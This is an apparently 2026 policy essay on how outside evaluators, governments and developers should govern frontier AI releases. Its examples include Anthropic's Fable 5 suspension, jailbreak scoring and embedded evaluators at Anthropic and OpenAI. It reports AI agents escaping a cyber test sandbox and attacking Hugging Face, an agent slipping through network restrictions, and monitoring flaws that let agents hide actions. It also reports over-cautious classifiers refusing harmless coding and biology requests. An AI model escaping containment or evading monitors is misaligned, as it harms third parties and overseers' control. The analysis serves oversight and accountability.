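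The training delay had a review date, while the release pause would end when the classifiers improved. Waiting for improvement is the better approach when a safeguard isn't ready, because a set date can arrive before the safeguard is fixed. But when Amodei described the pause, he gave no error rate that the classifiers had to reach and named nobody outside Anthropic who would check them.

Anthropic did have outside evaluators who might do this, from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, working inside the company with what Amodei called "employee-like access". thezvi welcomes the arrangement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered that access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

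### Outside findings and the developer's own

In three of these four cases, the developer acted on its own findings. The exception is GPT-5.6, where the officials asked for a limit before CAISI had finished testing, based on their view of the model's general capability. Neither they nor OpenAI published a specific finding that justified the limit.

UK AISI, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation, a result that bore directly on release. The system card covers the institute's work, but OpenAI's shorter safety overview lists seven main points about the launch without mentioning this result, and refers to outside jailbreak testing only in general terms. Readers of the overview could not tell whether the finding had changed a safeguard, delayed the launch or made no difference.

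Outside testing may still have an effect. Developers see their models first and can stop a bad one before any outsider tests it. Confidentiality may also hide cases in which a government's private warning delayed a launch. But when a developer acts on its own finding, it has chosen the test, the pass mark and the timing of the announcement. The four cases therefore provide little evidence about what a developer would do if an outside evaluator objected to a release that the developer considered safe.

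### Models that nobody can recall

Most release conditions are based on the assumption that the developer can reverse a release, which it cannot do with an open-weight model. Altman gave this reason in 2025 when he delayed OpenAI's planned open-weight model for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

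Suppose testers discover a dangerous flaw one month after launch, and the model stays useful to attackers for two years. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, it can end the exposure after one month, but if it has published the weights, the exposure could last the full two years. The developer may not learn about the harm, because it cannot see how people use a model on their own computers, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

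The evidence required before publishing weights should therefore be stronger. Testers should remove the model's refusals and retrain it on dangerous material, since anyone who downloads it can do the same. Classifiers and account bans should not count as mitigation, since anyone with published or stolen weights can run the model without them. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers for several months first. This would reveal some problems in real use, but not what attackers could do by retraining the model.

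Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that researchers need to study models directly and that companies may want to run them without sending private data to a developer. Withholding a model also prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already available to download. This last argument is strong for most models but weaker for the first open model to cross a severe threshold, because attackers cannot get the same help from an existing one. Developers should test whether an equally capable open model is already available rather than assume that a competitor will soon publish one.

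### Harm before release

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running its agents through a cyber test called ExploitGym. The agents escaped the test environment, broke into outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened.

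Refusing to release the unnamed model would not have prevented this harm. The agents were running without the protections used on released products, which OpenAI later tested and concluded would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its monitoring of research before the incident focused on training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

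OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also had a gap. It requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated Sol High for cyber capabilities, so the rule did not cover a model that took part in a real attack. Developers should set conditions for internal use based on a model's access as well as its capabilities, because a moderately capable agent with internet access may be more dangerous than a stronger one on an isolated computer.

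After the attack, OpenAI came close to such a system. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. For Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Digital Trends reports that an agent later got through a gap in the network restrictions and that OpenAI halted similar work again. Developers therefore also need a rule for withdrawing permission for internal use.

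Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but safety research can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Business Today reports that Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

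A short wait could let developers catch obvious faults before they affect the next model, but it would not be long enough for a problem whose cause takes months to find, as with Mythos 5's attempted attack in July. A fixed waiting period is most useful as a minimum, with work resuming only if the tests done during it give good results.

### Who should make the decision

The case for leaving release decisions to developers is that they know their models best and can act quickly. OpenAI announced limits on Astra the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, its Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI also showed that a developer can reject its own product when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra.

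But the company that judges the risk also loses money if it waits. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before he disclosed the delays, so it had new shareholders who might object to lost sales. A developer that is careful this year could become less careful after losing customers or changing its leadership.

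Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal legislation, CAISI would test the most capable models and recommend mitigations, but would not approve or block a release. The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish both the findings and its response. This would expose weak reasoning without letting a government agency control which products reach the market.

Khan, who analysed the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks this approach can work for most of the framework but is weakest for catastrophic risks. An explanation may embarrass a company, and a court may later make it pay, but neither can undo a mass poisoning. The objection is persuasive because these harms are the reason for special testing.

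An independent board committee, like the one in September's Joint Commitment, could stop a release without giving the government a veto. It could see confidential evidence and would have authority over the chief executive. It would need its own technical advisers and direct contact with outside evaluators, or it would mostly hear management's view. Its members would still serve a company whose investors want revenue. The committee is best suited to disputes within the company, such as those between a safety team and a product team.

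An evaluator with a veto would be the strongest check. Khan describes a system Anthropic proposed in June 2026, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. Johnson reports that in November Amodei suggested legislation could let CAISSI decide when a pause is necessary.

The GPT-5.6 preview shows why people might fear such a power. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the government's recent interventions as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called them "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that, without published criteria or an appeal, officials could favour one company over another. An evaluator also has little reason to take risks, because people will blame it for a disaster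 it allowed but rarely notice the benefits of a product it delayed.

These objections are good ones against a general power to refuse release, but weaker against a narrow veto. The evaluator would decide only whether the developer had met a condition that both had written down before testing. For example, it could block a release because it had found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, but not because it thought the model was bad for society or objected to the developer's customers or business plan. The developer could appeal to a second group of experts, who would have to answer within a fixed time.

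A developer could accept such a veto by contract, without any new law. This would work best with an evaluator that doesn't depend on the developer for money or future access. A duty to explain is enough for ordinary findings, but the developer should accept the narrow veto for severe, irreversible harms, because no other arrangement here lets someone without a stake in the launch stop it.

### Deadlines for the evaluator

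A developer that agrees to wait for an evaluator needs to know how long the wait could last. Otherwise an agency with too few staff could block a model by never finishing its work. A long review also keeps useful tools from customers and encourages developers to avoid voluntary testing. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government and AI companies were discussing release standards that would include timelines.

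OpenAI's plan would set a legal deadline for CAISI's evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of a shortage of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would protect the public least when CAISI was busiest, since a staff shortage could allow a dangerous model to be released.

Suppose an evaluator has two teams, each of which needs 30 days to test a model, and five developers submit models in the same week. Under a 30-day limit, three could reach the public without a completed test. This could easily happen when companies try to match each other's launches. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly or providing a version that doesn't work properly.

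More money would help, but it would not solve the problem quickly. Khan says a draft House bill implied funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. She thinks the main difficulty at that level would be hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay much more; computing power for tests is comparatively cheap.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In a fair version, the evaluation period would begin only when the evaluator has the final model and the promised access, and it would pause while the evaluator waits for the developer to answer a question. If the period ends and neither the developer's tests nor the evaluator's early results suggest a severe danger, the developer could release the model. If either does, the evaluator would get one extension of fixed length and would have to name the unfinished test, as it would after an inconclusive result. During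 the extension, the developer could offer the model to vetted users if the evidence supported that limited release.

The extension should also have a deadline. If the evaluator still cannot finish by then, another qualified evaluator should take over the remaining test. The developer should help arrange this before the first deadline, since finding a new evaluator and giving it secure access could take weeks. If an open-weight model is suspected of posing a severe danger, the developer should keep the weights private until someone completes the test.

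## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Giving evaluators time to finish before a release does not help with flaws discovered afterwards. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

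### Testing before the launch

Anthropic released the model on 9 June in two versions. It gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that defend computer networks and critical infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that pass sensitive requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers did this in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately made them cautious and expected them to redirect some harmless requests.

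According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

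UK AISI's result was less reassuring, because the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing. Anthropic disclosed this and launched anyway, arguing that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. That aim is reasonable for a model that a company runs on its own servers. But partial success in a short test is an inconclusive result about a severe risk, and Anthropic should have said beforehand what further result from UK AISI would delay the launch.

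Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and they did not object, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). However, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, according to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Part of the distrust concerned who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China.

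### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials by Friday morning. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't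 based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited only a "national security threat". David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of talks. These accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic was telling officials that the flaw was minor and may well have declined to withdraw a popular product over it.

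The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his letter at 5:21pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10pm.

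The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had consistently said remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule covers only certain countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

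### The dispute over seriousness

On the day of the order, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

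Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found.

The public case for the government's view comes mostly from short statements by officials, several of them unnamed. They said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not passed Mythos's level of capability. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. But according to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

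If Anthropic's tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests do not show whether a similar technique could have given them access to the abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Officials had some reason to worry about this, because a classifier that misses a fairly harmless request might also miss a dangerous one. But they gave no public example of this happening, and the thousands of hours of earlier testing had not found one.

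Anthropic's account also has a weakness. Anthropic had described the technique as reaching only routine defensive work, but it later listed exploit development among the "high-risk" activities that Fable 5's safeguards should block. The exploit code in Amazon's report appears to belong in that category. The safeguard had therefore probably failed in part, even if the failure gave attackers no real advantage. This justified a quick repair but, on the public evidence, not taking the model away from everyone.

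The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model without its cyber safeguards. Officials may have listed both versions because the underlying model is the same. They may also have wanted to control the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently provide such safeguards for any model.

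Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, but Mayer Brown notes that his letter offered no exemptions for Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but it probably returned first because officials could check a list of organisations, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

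On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic announced a new classifier and four commitments to the government, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

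Anthropic trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government and reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gave no figures from those tests. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards this highly, that weakens the case for the suspension, especially since Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such risks.

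The repair led to more wrongly refused requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say by how much. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had also become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions.

The safety benefit was probably small. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic gave its next model, Claude Opus 5, the same safeguards as Fable 5 except for looser limits on work with source-code vulnerabilities. Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it found.

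The four commitments, some of which continued existing work, were:

1. Before broad release, Anthropic will give government testers expanded access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. Its own staff will work alongside the testers.
2. When significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse appear, Anthropic will investigate quickly, notify the government and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
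3. Anthropic will create teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
4. Anthropic will work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The second commitment is the most useful because it applies after release and lets the government retest a fix. The first lets officials test a model before launch, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for a satisfactory result. None of the four commitments includes a deadline or a duty to withdraw a model when officials object, so the same dispute could happen again.

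### Anthropic's criteria for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up the work of expert attackers |
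| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential | It is public or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result, for example when there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational.

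By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored zero. Officials who believed it unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it much higher. The scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain, though it could not have settled the argument. CAISI could have tested the capability gain within days by giving the same tasks to other models.

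One problem is that the draft measures capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone else found it would have been serious, but one that revealed it today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a single flaw but is riskier for general hacking ability, because if several developers release more dangerous models at about the same time, a jailbreak of any one of them will look minor beside the others. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biology threshold, would help prevent this.

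Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Voluntary testing backed by compulsion

Because of the order, Anthropic took the models offline within five hours of the letter and, within three weeks, built a new safeguard against a flaw it considered minor. Its voluntary agreements could not have forced it to do either. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

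Anthropic had already done much of what developers are asked to do under a voluntary system. It had let the government test the safeguards and had announced its launch date in advance. If officials indeed raised no objection, other developers can learn little from the case about how to avoid the same treatment.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. This criticism has some merit, since Anthropic could have offered a short pause while both sides examined Amazon's report. But 90 minutes was too short to fix the flaw, and the company could not be sure what to fix because officials had given it no details.

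Export controls were also a poor match for the problem. They restrict users by nationality, but the jailbreak would have worked equally well for an American criminal. In practice the order cut off everyone, including the network defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws.

The lack of reasons made it hard to judge whether the government was acting fairly. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Nolan reports that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said it did not need their review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee,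 objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to accept terms it thought unnecessary, so its agreement to the new classifier is not good evidence that the old one was inadequate.

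Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such orders could discourage developers from being open with the government. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for this, because the finding came from Amazon rather than from a disclosure by Anthropic. But the concern is reasonable, since a developer that expects an immediate ban may prefer to fix its next flaw quietly.

Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Officials could have met some of these standards without a new law by describing the flaw in writing, setting a realistic deadline for the repair and naming who would check it. In a real emergency, they could suspend a model first and supply those details within a day or two.

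## Who should be told about findings and responses

During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the White House learned of Amazon's jailbreak within days, but officials gave the public few details of the danger they saw. The developer and evaluator should agree before a test begins on who will receive a serious finding. Four groups may need it: the developer's leadership and board, the government, other developers whose models may share the flaw, and the public.

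| Audience | What it needs | When | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and board | The evaluator's full report, objections from safety staff and the options for release | Before the release decision | Working attack instructions, except from the few people who must fix the flaw |
| Government | Enough evidence to repeat the test, the products affected and the planned fix | Immediately if the danger is severe, otherwise before release | Customers' private data and unrelated trade secrets |
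| Other developers | The type of flaw, a safe way to check for it and any fix that works | As soon as they may be exposed, and before the public | The first developer's weights, training methods and business plans |
| Public | What the evaluator found, what changed, who checked it and what risk remains | At release, or once a fix is in place | Working jailbreaks, attack steps and dangerous scientific details |

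Managers who want to launch a product may soften bad news in a summary, so the board should get the evaluator's own report. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust may request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not requested one for the report published in August 2026. He thinks it should at least request one for the next report.

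Developers should tell the government about a severe danger even before they have a fix, because officials may need to warn banks, hospitals or other likely targets. The Fable 5 order gave developers a reason to keep quiet about flaws, so the agency that receives these warnings should say in advance what it will do with them.

Competitors can exchange findings too. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks. These models had already been released, so the exercise doesn't show that rivals would warn each other before a launch, when a warning could reveal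 their plans.

Public disclosure can correct earlier mistakes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so few people who relied on the earlier assessment were likely to find the correction on their own.

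### What to keep secret

A developer can usually disclose that an attack exists without revealing how it works. After OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, it explained what an attacker could have done and how often the attack worked, but gave no instructions for repeating it.

Commercial secrets are harder to handle because the same training details may both explain a risk and help a competitor. Developers should label each redaction with its reason, such as security, privacy or commercial value, so that readers can tell whether it protects them or the company.

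Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably require outsiders to read its most sensitive records on company computers, provided they can still publish their conclusions.

### A response statement

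For each serious finding, the developer should publish a one- or two-page response statement. The table shows what the statement should contain, using a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring as an example. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, carried out the review between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The facts about the review come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

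| Part | What it should contain | The monitoring review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What the evaluator found, how serious it is and which version it affects | Flaws could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored |
| Developer's view | Whether the developer agrees, with reasons | OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards |
| Action | What changed and when, or why nothing changed | OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards |
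| Retest | Who repeated the test, and the result | METR and Redwood had not verified the patches |
| Residual risk | What could still go wrong, and who accepted that risk | OpenAI should say whether any agent had used the flaws and what its monitoring can still miss |
| Evaluator's comment | The evaluator's view in its own words, including limits on its access | METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose redactions |

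OpenAI received a 61-page report on this review. Most of the report should stay private, since it could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent avoid the monitors. But a retest result would reveal very little, and without one the public has only OpenAI's assurance that the patches work.

The evaluator's comment is important because the developer and the evaluator may read the same evidence differently. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, as a good comment would. A developer could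 still publish a misleading statement, which is one argument for penalizing false statements.

Recent system cards contain some of these parts. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covered UK AISI's attacks, the patches and the remaining risks, but did not report a complete retest. Its GPT-6 Astra card covers UK AISI's alignment evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with the company's conclusion that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. A response statement would put an outsider's view beside such claims.

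Evaluators often publish their comments separately. METR released its own summary for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. METR's October 2025 post on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, comes closer to a response statement because it presents both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

### How evaluators lose their independence

An evaluator with too little time sees only what the developer provides first. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If they had left after two days, they would have written their report without those transcripts. The researchers also had so much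 material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Payment creates a conflict of interest because the developer can hire a gentler evaluator next time. METR avoids this by refusing payment for its risk assessments. It said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs developers to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

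A developer with the right to approve publication can suppress a finding. OpenAI had this right over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had accepted the same condition for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Evaluators may hold back even when they control the text. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis and tone. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement in writing, editing and redacting the report. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.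 Such protection would reduce this pressure most if it barred developers from ending an evaluator's access over an unwelcome conclusion.

### The condition of CAISSI

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, but politicians can direct its work or neglect it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, describes CAISSI as weak and unsettled. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also the centre's acting director.

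The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its predecessor had been more open, and in 2024 it published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported the awkward finding that jailbreaks could get "answers that should have been prevented" from the model.

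Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. Both former officials were anonymous, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. But their account fits an earlier story by The Information, summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, about a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult.

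*Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would temporarily run the cyber office. He is also director of national intelligence and head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. If the reporting plan still stands, some of the people who test models would answer to an official who also runs the intelligence agencies and coordinates AI policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter because he thinks this encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

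Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since $10 million is about a tenth of the yearly funding implied by the draft House bill that Khan discussed. Senior officials also made the main government decisions about GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, and they might have decided better with the centre's testers present.

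The centre could advise the White House without letting it control what the public learns. The centre could publish a short summary of each evaluation within a fixed time after release, signed by the technical staff, and disclose any change that a political appointee requested. The unpublished White House testing framework may contain such a rule, but outsiders can't check.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

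An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its staff, records and internal models. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The companies took a harder line in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. They feared an evaluator might take secrets to a rival. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before.

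Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of these six.

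METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. These terms are much better than those for Sol, because readers would at least learn if the two sides disagreed about a redaction.

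In October, only METR had this level of access. Anthropic planned three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

### OpenAI's four assessors

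OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a research lab, will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

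thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what Apollo and Transluce may publish about OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce has less freedom, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

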